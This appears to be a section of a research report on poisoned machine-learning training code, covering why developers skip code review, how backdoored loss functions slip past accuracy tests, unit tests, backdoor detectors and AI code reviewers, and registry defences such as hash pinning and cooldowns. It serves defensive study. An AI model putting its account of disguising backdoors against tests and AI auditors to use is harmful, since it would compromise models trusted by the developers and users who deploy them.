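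Bounty hunters also read this code. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, collected 180 known vulnerabilities in packages related to language models. Of these, 148 came from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. The share is inflated because Hu and colleagues kept huntr's report whenever the same flaw appeared in several databases, but outsiders clearly spend time looking for faults in this code. They typically find flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and a person searching for those has little reason to check whether the code computes a loss correctly.

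Ordinary users also sometimes notice that a package has been compromised. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe how the hijacking of Ultralytics was discovered. Developers reported on GitHub that the package on PyPI did not match the source, so at least one user had compared the two or found the difference some other way. The main discussion drew more than 150 interactions. Users of other projects that depended on Ultralytics, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, independently reported that their machines were mining cryptocurrency, a sign that altered training code would not have given them.

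### Training code in particular

None of these studies measured how often people read the code of a training library. The closest evidence concerns downloaded models, packages in general and company procedures, and direct inspection is uncommon in all three. Even fewer developers probably read the loss functions of an installed library, since they can use it without opening its files. Research repositories may be an exception, because developers often copy them to change them and have to read at least the parts they edit.

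A rough calculation shows how rare careful reading would have to be for an alteration to escape everyone. Suppose that *n* users train with altered code, and each independently has the same chance *p* of reading the altered lines and recognising them. The chance that all of them miss it is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 35 per cent of respondents said they examine code. If *p*, the chance that a user notices an alteration, were also 35 per cent, an alteration would go unnoticed by all 20 users in a group only about once in 5,500 attempts. Taken literally, the survey would therefore mean that any popular library is nearly immune to code poisoning, although researchers cite it to show that such attacks are practical.

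The chance that a firm notices the alteration must be far lower than 35 per cent, because someone who reports examining code may still miss one bad line among thousands. If each of the 160 firms with compromised models in the earlier example had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, all of them would miss it about 20 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, all of them would miss it about 85 per cent of the time. These figures assume that firms check independently, but real users tend to skip the same dull files and trust the same well-known names, which makes it likelier that all of them miss the same change.

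The surveys cannot distinguish between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, though that difference could determine whether a wide-net attack succeeds. A better study would ask users of one widely used training library which files they had opened in the version they run, then test whether they could explain what those files do. There is good evidence that most people who reuse models do not habitually read the code, and it is reasonable to infer the same about training libraries. The evidence does not establish that an altered line in a popular library would go unread for months, and it is weaker still for the largest frameworks, where a second person often handles changes before release.

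## Why developers do not check

Liu and colleagues found in a survey that most users of outside models do not examine the code, which they blame on a lack of knowledge, tools and awareness. Interviews support part of that explanation, but the effort involved and reliance on other people seem to matter at least as much. These reasons affect what would get developers to check. A warning might be enough for those who do not know that code can compromise a model, but even well-informed developers will carry on as before if reading the code takes more effort than it is likely to save.

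### Knowledge and responsibility

The most detailed evidence comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 people who build models or prepare data for them, and asked why their teams did not defend against attacks on machine learning. They recruited through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The participants had 1 to 14 years of experience and worked on everything from sales forecasts to speech recognition.

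Nearly half of the 21 participants did not know that such attacks were a subject of study, and only one had put any defence in place. Several thought security meant protecting data and passwords and had no bearing on models. One considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Their employers' compulsory courses covered topics such as phishing and safe passwords. None had come across attacks on models in an online course, and only a few had done so at university. Only one, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a task that required considering them.

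Participants also disagreed about whose job it would be to protect a model. One said that nobody in particular was responsible for security. Others named the security programmers, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. A data scientist in banking counted on the security team as the first line of defence, but had never worked with them on a project.

Most of the developers tested their models. One promised a treat to any colleague who could break a new model by feeding it odd inputs. But only one developer had tested a model for weaknesses to deliberate attack. Some mentioned code reviews, but Mink and colleagues think the reviewers probably did not look for such weaknesses.

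When asked how they would defend a model, many developers said they would look for a ready-made tool, such as a Python package with built-in protection. Such a tool may be a sensible defense against malicious inputs, but using one against code poisoning means installing more code that the developer has not read.

Chen and Pattabiraman cite the interviews by Mink and colleagues to support their assumption that users will not find an attack by reading the code. The inference is reasonable, but Mink and colleagues did not measure this, and their interviews were about malicious inputs and training data, not code that developers obtain from others. A developer who has never heard of a backdoor may still read a repository to learn how it works. The sample was also small and drawn from freelancers, and Mink and colleagues do not generalise from it.

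Other studies report similar gaps in knowledge. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and concluded that awareness was low because functionality took priority over security, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

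In a survey of 12 people, Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no significant difference. The two tests for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.056 and 0.101. With so few respondents and the usual cut-off of 0.05, one or two different answers could have reversed some of these results. They recruited some respondents at a conference in 2023, so the survey is older than its publication date suggests.

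Many developers worry about these attacks, so ignorance cannot fully explain why they rarely check. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), practitioners are most concerned about poisoning and model theft, while most research deals with inputs crafted to fool a finished model. Even practitioners who know the risks struggle to judge how secure their own systems are. In a study of what developers report about AI projects, Nguyen and colleagues used a trained classifier to search 2.2 million discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub and counted about 313,000, or 14 per cent, as related to security. The classifier makes mistakes, but a count that high suggests that developers are not generally indifferent to security.

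Security expertise does not guarantee that people check the code either. Nearly half of the security researchers in Liu and colleagues' survey did not say that they examine the code of outside models.

### Too much code, and code that is hard to judge

For *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 contributors to popular packages in the Rust programming language. Only 24 per cent said they always or often review the incoming code before they add or update a package. The figure for ordinary users may well be lower, since Hamer and colleagues invited only developers who had worked with at least five others on these packages.

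Many respondents also explained their habits in their own words. In 29 answers, they said that reviewing every change is too hard because a project has many dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. In data collected by Hamer and colleagues, the 1,000 most downloaded Rust packages depended on 724 others outside that group. The repositories behind these packages received 109,512 sets of changes in two years, an average of about one a week each. At that rate, a program that relied on 40 such repositories would receive about 40 sets of changes a week. The rate varies widely between projects, and Python training libraries may change faster or slower.

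Developers cope by reading selectively. In 44 answers, respondents said they skim an update for anything noteworthy, for instance by reading the changelog, the maintainers' list of changes. An attacker who publishes an altered release is unlikely to list the alteration there. In another 28 answers, respondents put more weight on reviewing a package before adding it than on reviewing its updates. That habit leaves developers exposed to hijackings like those of 2026, which arrived as updates.

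A developer who reads the altered lines in machine-learning code may still be unable to judge them. Chen and Pattabiraman chose to alter the loss computation and the model definition partly for this reason. A customised loss often combines several calculations on the model, the inputs and the correct answers, and only someone who knows the method can tell which ones belong. Unusual model designs can also have innocent purposes. For example, researchers have added extra normalisation layers to make models harder to fool or better at recognising rare categories. A reader could easily mistake the extra normalisation step in Chen and Pattabiraman's attack for such an improvement.

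A developer does not have to read all the code, though. Someone who trains one kind of model uses a small part of a large library, and the median PyPI update that Imtiaz and Williams studied changed only about 77 lines. Whether reading the code is worth the effort depends on how much a developer has to cover and what is at stake.

### What reading would cost

Suppose a library has 50,000 lines and a competent reader gets through 200 an hour. Reading it all takes 250 hours, which costs 25,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. An audit pays for itself if

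*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the library is poisoned, *d* the chance that the reader would find the alteration, *L* the loss that a compromised model would cause and *C* the cost of reading. If the loss is 1 million dollars and the reader never misses anything, the audit pays only if the chance of poisoning exceeds 2.5 per cent. If the reader would miss half of all alterations, the chance has to exceed 5 per cent.

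The table applies the same assumptions, with a perfect reader, to smaller tasks and to a shared audit.

| What somebody reads | Lines | Hours | Cost to each firm | Chance of poisoning above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole library, for one firm | 50,000 | 250 | $25,000 | 2.5% |
| Only the parts that one firm's training uses | 5,000 | 25 | $2,500 | 0.25% |
| One update of median size | 77 | 0.4 | About $39 | 0.004% |
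| The whole library, shared by 1,000 firms | 50,000 | 250 | $25 | 0.0025% |

The cost of reading in the third row is low because it covers only one update of one package, and the percentage is the chance that this update is poisoned. A firm that read one such update a month for each of 40 dependencies would spend about 18,500 dollars a year. The actual cost would be higher, because some updates are far larger than the median.

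The results depend heavily on how much the developer stands to lose. A student with a course project has almost nothing to lose, so it is not worth spending an afternoon checking somebody else's loss function. For a company with 100 million dollars at stake, reading the whole library is worth the cost once *p* reaches 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000. Neither can do this calculation properly, because nobody has a good estimate of *p*.

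Developers seem to reason roughly this way. In 32 answers to the Rust survey, developers said the context made a review unnecessary, as with a toy project, and in 5 they said malicious or vulnerable code was too rare to justify the effort. Hamer and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 134 developers and 17 security experts, which found code review was the best safeguard against attacks through dependencies but among the most expensive.

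### Waiting for somebody else to read it

The last row of the table suggests that the users of a library should share one audit, but a firm can benefit from an audit without paying for it, which economists call free-riding. Suppose the chance of poisoning is 0.1 per cent. Each of 1,000 firms then faces an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, and together they face 1 million, which is 40 times the audit's price of 25,000 dollars. But no firm will pay that price on its own to avoid an expected loss of 1,000 dollars.

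The problem remains even when an audit would save a single firm more than it costs. At a chance of 5 per cent, each firm's expected loss is 50,000 dollars, so it would gain by paying 25,000 dollars for an audit if nobody else did. It would gain more if another firm paid and published the result. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the firms are alike and cannot coordinate, the standard solution is for each to audit with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between paying and waiting. This happens when the chance that nobody else audits is one half, because the expected loss from waiting is then 25,000 dollars, the same as the price of an audit.

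With two firms, each audits half the time, and the chance that neither does is 25 per cent. With 1,000 firms, each audits only about 0.07 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 50 per cent. A library with more users is therefore less likely to be audited. The calculation in the previous section showed that more users made discovery more likely, but it held each user's chance of noticing the alteration constant. If people read less of the code because they assume that others will read it, some or all of that benefit disappears.

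The model exaggerates the difficulty because real firms differ and can talk to each other. A large company might pay for an audit whatever the others do. But many developers rely on others. In 32 answers to the Rust survey, respondents said they trusted the projects, the community and the tools to keep dependencies safe. Some respondents warned that this trust may be misplaced.

This reliance is only partly justified. In the Rust repositories, somebody other than the author had reviewed or merged about 53 per cent of the changes. Imtiaz and Williams studied some of the most downloaded packages in four registries, and only 9 per cent of them had a complete review record for every recent update. In nine answers to the Rust survey, respondents wrote that open-source work is voluntary and that nobody should expect reviews without a support contract. Users who assume that a maintainer has read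 everything may therefore be relying on someone who never agreed to do so.

Other people do sometimes check, as when users noticed that the Ultralytics package did not match its source code. Developers can therefore reasonably believe that somebody will eventually notice a problem, but it is less safe to assume that somebody has already examined the version they are about to install.

### Stars, downloads and familiar names

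Since developers cannot read everything, they look for signs that code is trustworthy. In a survey by Hamer and colleagues, about half the respondents said that the reputation of a change's authors and reviewers always or often affected how carefully they reviewed it. When asked what else affected their review, respondents most often named popularity (52 mentions).

Developers have difficulty using reputation to judge code because they often do not recognise the people who worked on it. Hamer and colleagues showed each respondent ten names, including some of the respondent's collaborators according to project records. The records linked the respondent to the named person in 1,375 cases, usually because one had reviewed the other's code or both had changed the same file within 30 days. Respondents remembered working directly with the person in only 18 per cent of these cases, and had never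 heard of the person in 41 per cent.

Popularity is easier to see but also easier to fake. Sellers offer GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues built a tool to find out how common fake stars are. It searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within the same 30-day periods.

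The tool flagged about 6 million stars and identified 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to acquire them. By January 2025, about 90 per cent of those repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. That suggests the tool was mostly right, although it does not prove that any particular star was bought. In July 2024, the peak month, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

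Most of the vanished repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they probably contained malware. Among the surviving repositories they examined, AI and language models were the second-largest category, after spam and phishing. Many of these AI repositories held code for academic papers or start-up products. A researcher who uses star counts to choose between two implementations of the same method could therefore be relying on inflated numbers.

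Fake stars still seem a poor way to spread poisoned training code. They made up at most about 1 per cent of all stars in any month, and a study by He and colleagues found that they attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. The suspected campaigns were linked to 738 packages, 159 of them on PyPI, and about 70 per cent of the 738 had no dependent packages. An attacker who wants many victims would do better to alter a library that is genuinely popular.

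Safety labels can also lead developers to skip reading the code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 53 people who had loaded or shared models rated their comfort with short scripts. When a script for the Keras framework turned on "safe mode", average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about hidden commands fell from 44 to 8. The paper also describes ways its authors found to bypass safe mode.

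A similar PyTorch option loads only a model's weights, so the user must get the model's code separately. The number of participants worried about hidden commands fell from 28 to 13 with this option, although they knew that the code might come from somebody else. The option limits what a weight file can do but does not protect against poisoned model code.

Nearly three-quarters of the participants also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads. When the researchers uploaded their test attacks there, two received the overall label "Safe" because none of the scanners could handle the file format. Users cannot tell from this label whether the scanners were able to check the file.

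### Code that an assistant chose

Another increasingly common reason developers do not read code is that they did not choose or write it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on request, can pick a training library, install it and write the script that calls it. Its user may look only at the finished model's test score and never see the project's name or the files that even someone skimming the repository would see.

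How often this happens is uncertain. The interviews and surveys above did not measure it, and most of their evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show whether developers read code less often because of agents or whether agents have merely taken over from people who would not have read it anyway. It is also unclear how carefully agents examine the packages they install. Assistants tend to suggest packages that do not exist, which is some reason to doubt that agents check carefully.

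AI agents could also weaken the argument that reading code costs too much. Suppose an agent could read the 50,000 lines for 50 dollars and would catch an alteration one time in ten. With 1 million dollars at stake, the reading would be worth its cost if the chance of poisoning were above 0.05 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the perfect human reader. The price and detection rate are invented, and whether an AI reviewer would find a planted change is a separate question. But if machine reading becomes this cheap, cost will no longer be a good reason to leave code unread.

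### The case for not reading

On these figures, most individual developers are right not to audit their libraries. None of the hijacked packages described earlier is known to have altered its users' models. If a firm estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an alteration and a possible loss of 1 million dollars, it should spend no more than 100 dollars on prevention. That pays for one hour of reading, or 200 lines of code. A non-specialist would probably learn little from spending that hour on a loss function.

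People rely on others' inspections in most areas of life. A hospital does not test every drug it buys, because the manufacturer and a regulator have already done so. By this reasoning, telling each developer to read more code is misguided, and developers instead need a body, which does not yet exist, to audit widely used training code and publish the results. The sums above support this argument, since an audit that is a bad investment for any one firm can be an excellent one for all of them together.

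The argument is weaker for organisations with more to lose. A large bank or hospital group could justify an audit for its own protection, and publishing the result would protect smaller users at no extra cost. Yet even the large companies that Williams and Migues studied had barely begun to vet outside components.

Developers skip even checks that take almost no effort, so effort cannot be the only reason they do not check. Nguyen and colleagues, in their study of vulnerable models, cite research showing that repositories for language-model software often depend on packages with publicly known flaws. An automated tool can compare a project's packages with a list of such flaws in moments. The tool would not find an altered loss function that nobody had reported, but developers who do not act on published warnings are unlikely to start reading source code just because it becomes easier.

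## Whether reading or testing the code would reveal the change

The fourth premise of the argument is that ordinary tests miss a poisoned change. This is true of the most common test, which measures accuracy on held-out data, and of any library test that ignores the value of the loss. Stricter tests could catch some of the published attacks, but they need a trustworthy version of the code to compare with. Reading training code does expose errors, but mostly when the reader already has a clue about where to look. This weakens a common objection to the whole argument, that developers need only read the code.

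### Accuracy on test data

An accuracy test measures average performance on ordinary inputs. The taxi firm's backdoored model gives the right fare for every test trip unless a passenger wrote "heron" in the booking note. If a trigger occurs by accident in one input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99 per cent chance of not containing it. If one input does contain it, the model gets one more answer wrong and its measured accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point.

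Learning the second task may also slightly reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, but the developer usually has no clean model to compare it with. Most of the backdoors described earlier reduce accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and differences of that size also arise without a backdoor. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy measured on 10,000 test inputs has a standard error of 0.3 points from the choice of inputs alone. Training adds more variation. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed by up to 2.9 points.

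Developers also check that the loss falls during training, but it falls in many faulty runs too. The slides for *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describe the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 processors. The loss curve looked healthy while copies of the weights on different processors became different from each other. The team took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the fault.

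### Tests that come with a library

Most libraries include unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code on a fixed input and report a failure if the result is wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai checked only the *shape* of the loss, meaning how many numbers the code returns and how they are arranged.

In the taxi model, a shape test would not detect the altered code. For the 3-kilometre trip, the correct loss is 9 and the code that halves the fare returns 2.25, but both are single numbers. A test that checked for the value 9 would catch the change.

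The same test would catch the "heron" backdoor. With the first weight at 2 and the second at 0, the model predicts 6 euros for the altered copy of the trip. This is the attacker's target, so the loss on the copy is 0. If the code weights the two losses equally, it returns 4.5 instead of 9.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's finding is several years old, and some training software now tests the values it computes. A test file in VeOmni, a training library, compares losses and gradient size, with a default tolerance of 0.01. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM compares short training runs with reference runs. A related project, Megatron-Bridge, requires developers to compare a model's output on one prompt with that of the Hugging Face version.

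Test coverage is uneven, however. In April 2025 somebody asked the developers of verl, a library with more than 21,000 GitHub stars, to test whether two equivalent ways of dividing up a batch give the same loss. The request, verl's *Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025), was still listed as open in July 2026. Tests stored beside the code also don't protect against people who can change the tests.

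### Why an exact comparison is hard

Two correct training runs rarely give identical numbers. Developers can fix the random starting weights and the order of the examples, but rounding can still differ between runs. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention this kind of randomness as a reason training results are hard to test.

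The differences are much smaller after one step than after a whole run, because they have had no time to build up. Wen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, use this in a system that checks training software. One of its tests runs a single step and compares the gradient *g* with a gradient *g*ᵣ from a separate, more precise implementation:

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ᵣ‖ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖

The test fails if *s* is more than four times the noise level, which is measured beforehand by repeating a correct step and by changing the numerical precision. In trials of the test on three models and three frameworks, runs without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise level, and failing steps with a known defect scored at least 4.35 times. This gap is narrow, so a slight defect could fall under the limit.

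A backdoor that takes up much of the update would change it more than slightly. In the earlier example of two balanced losses, the clean gradient was (2, 0) and the combined gradient was (0.4, 0.8). Their difference has a length of about 1.79, which makes *s* about 0.89. The test would fail unless the noise level were above 22 per cent. Wen and colleagues built the system to find accidents and report no trial on deliberate changes. Testing one step also does not rule out changes in later steps.

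The comparison also needs a reference that does not share the suspect code, because if both sides run the same altered function, their results will match. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing results from two kinds of processor missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. They had no independent implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a new model, so they did not judge its layers. Developers who run a stranger's unusual model code are likely to lack an independent implementation too.

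### An honest error that lasted three years

Accidental errors give a rough idea of how long a wrong calculation can survive in popular code. The best-documented one concerns *gradient accumulation*, a way to train with large batches on a processor that lacks the memory for them. The code splits a batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and only then changes the weights. The result should be the same as for the undivided batch.

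In Hugging Face's transformers library it was not. The code computed the mean loss per token for each micro-batch and then averaged the means. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. Averaging the means gives

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

but if every token counts equally, the loss is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

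The faulty rule gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times the influence of a token in the long one. If the two mean losses are swapped, the rule produces a loss of 3.0 instead of the correct 3.8, so the reported loss can be too low as well as too high.

Daniel and Michael (2024), the makers of the fine-tuning software Unsloth, report in *Bugs in LLM Training* that a researcher first noticed the problem in 2021 and that another user, Benjamin Marie, rediscovered it in October 2024. Both found it by comparing runs that should have matched. Daniel and Michael then split a batch of 16 into different numbers of micro-batches and found that the loss rose with the number. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves coincided, which showed them that the fault was in that step.

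Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) reports that the company changed its code within a day of hearing from Unsloth, starting with the most popular models. The new code divides the total loss by the total number of tokens. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, Mueller (2024) describes how the transformers team reproduced the error and found the same flaw in training spread over several processors, where each processor averages over its own tokens. After the correction, his divided and undivided runs agreed to about five decimal places. Hugging Face later added a gradient accumulation test and a corrected example to its Accelerate library.

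The wrong loss remained in this widely used library for three years, while users trained models with it, tested their accuracy and mostly noticed nothing wrong. However, the problem was first reported in 2021, and Hugging Face described the old behaviour as a default that users were expected to replace when it did not suit them. A backdoor could not have stayed in the library as an accepted default after someone had reported it.

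PyTorch users learned of a different silent error in 2021. PyTorch can start several worker processes to load data faster, and on many systems each began as a copy of the main program. The copies included the state of NumPy's random number generator, so all the workers could draw the same "random" numbers and apply the same crops and flips to different images. Training ran without an error message, but the training data was less varied than developers intended.

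### Tools that look for silent errors

After analysing 88 real silent errors, Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such faults sooner. It learns rules from training programs known to work, then checks a new run for violations. One rule might be that copies of the same weights on different processors stay equal. In a test on 20 real errors, TrainCheck caught 18 within one training iteration, while existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

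Simpler checks do much worse on real errors. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 checks on one batch of data, typically in about a second, such as whether every weight changes after a step and whether the answer for one example is independent of the others. The tool caught 78 per cent of the bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 models. But only 3 of the 18 errors released with TrainCheck, and 3 of 28 reproduced from the programming site Stack Overflow, were of a kind it could detect.

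Few of these quick checks seem likely to stop a backdoor. The most relevant one compares an untrained model's loss with the value expected from random guessing, about 6.9 for 1,000 equally likely categories. An untrained model's predictions on the attacker's task are also close to random, so the losses on the normal task and the attacker's task both start near 6.9, as does any weighted average of them.

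In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Amazon's system on five models and three training frameworks and found 61 problems. They call 32 of these silent because training continued without an error and the loss still fell.

| What found the problem first | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one stage, such as loading or saving, with a reference | 26 | 23 |
| Comparing one training step with a reference | 10 | 6 |
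| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Running the whole recipe and watching for instability | 21 | 1 |

Comparison with a reference was the first check to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Whole training runs, the method closest to what most developers do, found one. The table's figure for reading is low, at four problems, but it does not measure what a dedicated reader would find, because nobody reviewed all the code line by line. A coding agent came across the four while preparing the other checks, one of them in a trial launch.

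### Accidents and attacks

Accidental errors are an imperfect guide to deliberate ones, and not all the differences favour the attacker. An attacker can read a library's public tests and write a change that passes them. The accumulation error altered the loss whenever micro-batches had different lengths, so anyone who compared two settings could see it. A backdoor may produce no such discrepancy.

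On the other hand, a backdoor usually has to add code. The altered loss computation described earlier lengthens training because it copies the data and runs extra passes through the model. The accumulation error was a single average in the wrong place, and it looked reasonable to people who read it. In an undated forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user who had studied that part of the code for a day and a half asked whether the averaging was "plain wrong". A reply defended it as the natural extension of an averaged loss. The user wanted a sum and had not identified the problem of unequal lengths, but he was right to suspect the averaging. Extra code that generates made-up inputs and labels would be harder to defend once a reader had understood it.

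Estimates of how long errors last are also biased downwards, because they leave out silent faults that nobody has noticed.

### Tests of the finished model

Tests designed for hostile models have also missed such changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov adapted their attack to pass three kinds of backdoor defence while lowering ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.9 points. Chen and Pattabiraman's poisoned models also passed standard privacy audits.

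In both cases the attackers knew the tests in advance, and a different test might have worked. But developers who train on their own trusted data seldom have a reason to run a backdoor detector, since most detectors are meant for models or data from somebody else.

### Reading the code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspecting and analyzing source code can reveal backdoors like theirs. A reader who knows what a loss function should do has a fair chance of noticing that the backdoored one does more.

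The evidence against relying on inspection comes mainly from Li and colleagues, who had two AI models review their altered model code. Gemini 3 Pro audited it 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither recognised the poisoning or the extraction of training data in any audit. Four conventional scanners, which search for known patterns of malicious code, also gave no alerts.

The attackers ran this test on code they had written to pass it, so it is closer to a demonstration than a measure of how well AI models review code. If each audit had a 10 per cent chance of success, the rate assumed earlier for a 50-dollar AI review, 30 independent audits would all fail about 4 per cent of the time, which suggests that the rate for this code is lower. At the same rate of 10 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol's ten audits would all fail about 35 per cent of the time, so the result for that model is much less certain.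 Repeated audits of one program also reveal little about other programs.

The AI auditors found the code somewhat unusual, describing it as non-standard engineering or routine data handling. Such a remark could prompt a cautious developer to ask more questions, but honest research code is often non-standard too, and developers would soon stop paying attention to a reviewer who queried all of it. Li and colleagues concede that someone who traced the data through the code by hand might discover the attack.

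AI review has also caught accidental errors. While preparing the checks at Amazon, the coding agent read the code that loads gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, and found that it swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the model's 32 expert modules. The matrices are square, so no shape check could catch the swap. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed the stability tests. A comparison of one training step then confirmed the error.

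Reading the code was even more productive when a failed test had narrowed the search. Wen and colleagues report that 50 of their 61 diagnoses traced the fault into the code itself. The agent worked from records of the failed run and smaller experiments, and a human reviewer confirmed each problem. Someone who reads a library before using it has no failed test to start from, and a backdoor that does not affect accuracy will not cause one.

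A fairer test of reading would give human and AI reviewers a mix of clean and altered versions of the same training code, without telling them which was which, and count both the alterations they found and the clean lines they wrongly flagged. People unconnected with the attack would have to choose the alterations. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that developers need only read the code to find deliberate changes remains untested, though Li and colleagues' 30 failures do not refute it.

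### When the package is not the code in the repository

Developers can read a repository's source code carefully and still miss a malicious change, because the registry delivers a separate package and an ordinary installation doesn't compare the two. LiteLLM's repository, for example, was clean during both attacks.

A repository and its packaged release can also differ for innocent reasons, which can mislead someone reading the code. When Hugging Face corrected the accumulation error, it told users to install the code from its repository because the next packaged release was not out yet. Someone who read the repository that day would have seen the correct rule, while the newest package still contained the wrong one. Later, in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of packaged version 4.46.1 reported a loss that was far too large, and the problem disappeared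 with the development version from GitHub.

Reviewers therefore have to read the installed files of both the library and its dependencies, in the exact versions that will run. Of the 61 problems at Amazon, 27 were in a framework's dependencies, so a developer who read only the framework's own code would have missed those.

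## Protections that do not depend on every developer reading the code

Most developers will not read their training code, and those who do may miss a carefully disguised change. Other protections work at the registry, on the training machine, or through a few specialists who read the code for everyone. The registry measures have the most evidence behind them, but that evidence comes from hijacked packages. These measures do little against a change that a project's own maintainers have accepted.

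### Fixing which files the installer accepts

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different one. A developer who pins by hash keeps a lock file listing the expected fingerprint of every package, and the installer refuses any file that does not match. This limits the spread of altered code, because a new release is installed only after somebody updates the lock file.

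PyPI warns that a list of packages and version numbers is not a lock file because it lacks the fingerprints. After the March attack, LiteLLM published fingerprints of the releases it had audited so that users could check their own copies against them.

A pinned project stays on old code, including its known flaws, until somebody updates it, and each update could let in a bad release. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated the lock file of a machine-learning experiment during the LiteLLM attack and so installed the malware. If a developer pins a file after it has been poisoned, the pin also keeps the poisoned version in place.

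Pinning only the version number used to leave developers exposed to another kind of attack. One release can contain many files, for different operating systems and versions of Python, and a project could add more years later. Someone who stole the project's upload token could therefore have added a poisoned file to an old, trusted release. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that the registry now blocks new files on releases more than 14 days old, through a change its staff merged on 8 July. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method.

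The rule inconveniences few projects. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, maintainers complained that the rule broke their rehearsals on TestPyPI, a practice copy of the registry. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because it has not formally defined when a release is closed. The rule also does not stop attackers from publishing new releases, as they did in the hijackings of 2026.

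### Waiting before installing

Developers can set a cooldown, which makes their installer ignore releases younger than a certain age. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the three major Python installers, pip, uv and Poetry, all offer this. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. GitHub's reason, quoted by SecurityWeek, is that three days outlasts most attacks without delaying updates more than necessary.

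There is strong evidence that waiting before installing new releases protects against hijacked packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks, mostly on npm, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

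Few projects chose to delay dependency updates before Dependabot made a delay the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects, or about 9 per cent, adopted a cooldown over ten months.

Santos-Grueiro's figures can include only discovered attacks. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a credential stealer that stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. If an altered loss function stayed in place for 180 days, a seven-day wait would shorten a user's exposure by only about 4 per cent.

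Waiting might also stop working if everyone did it, because nobody would be left to find the malware. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait treat everyone else as unpaid testers, who get hacked and raise the alarm. The March attack partly supports him, because users raised the alarm. Willison (2026) reports that one of them, Callum McMahon, used the AI model Claude to confirm the malware before reporting it to PyPI.

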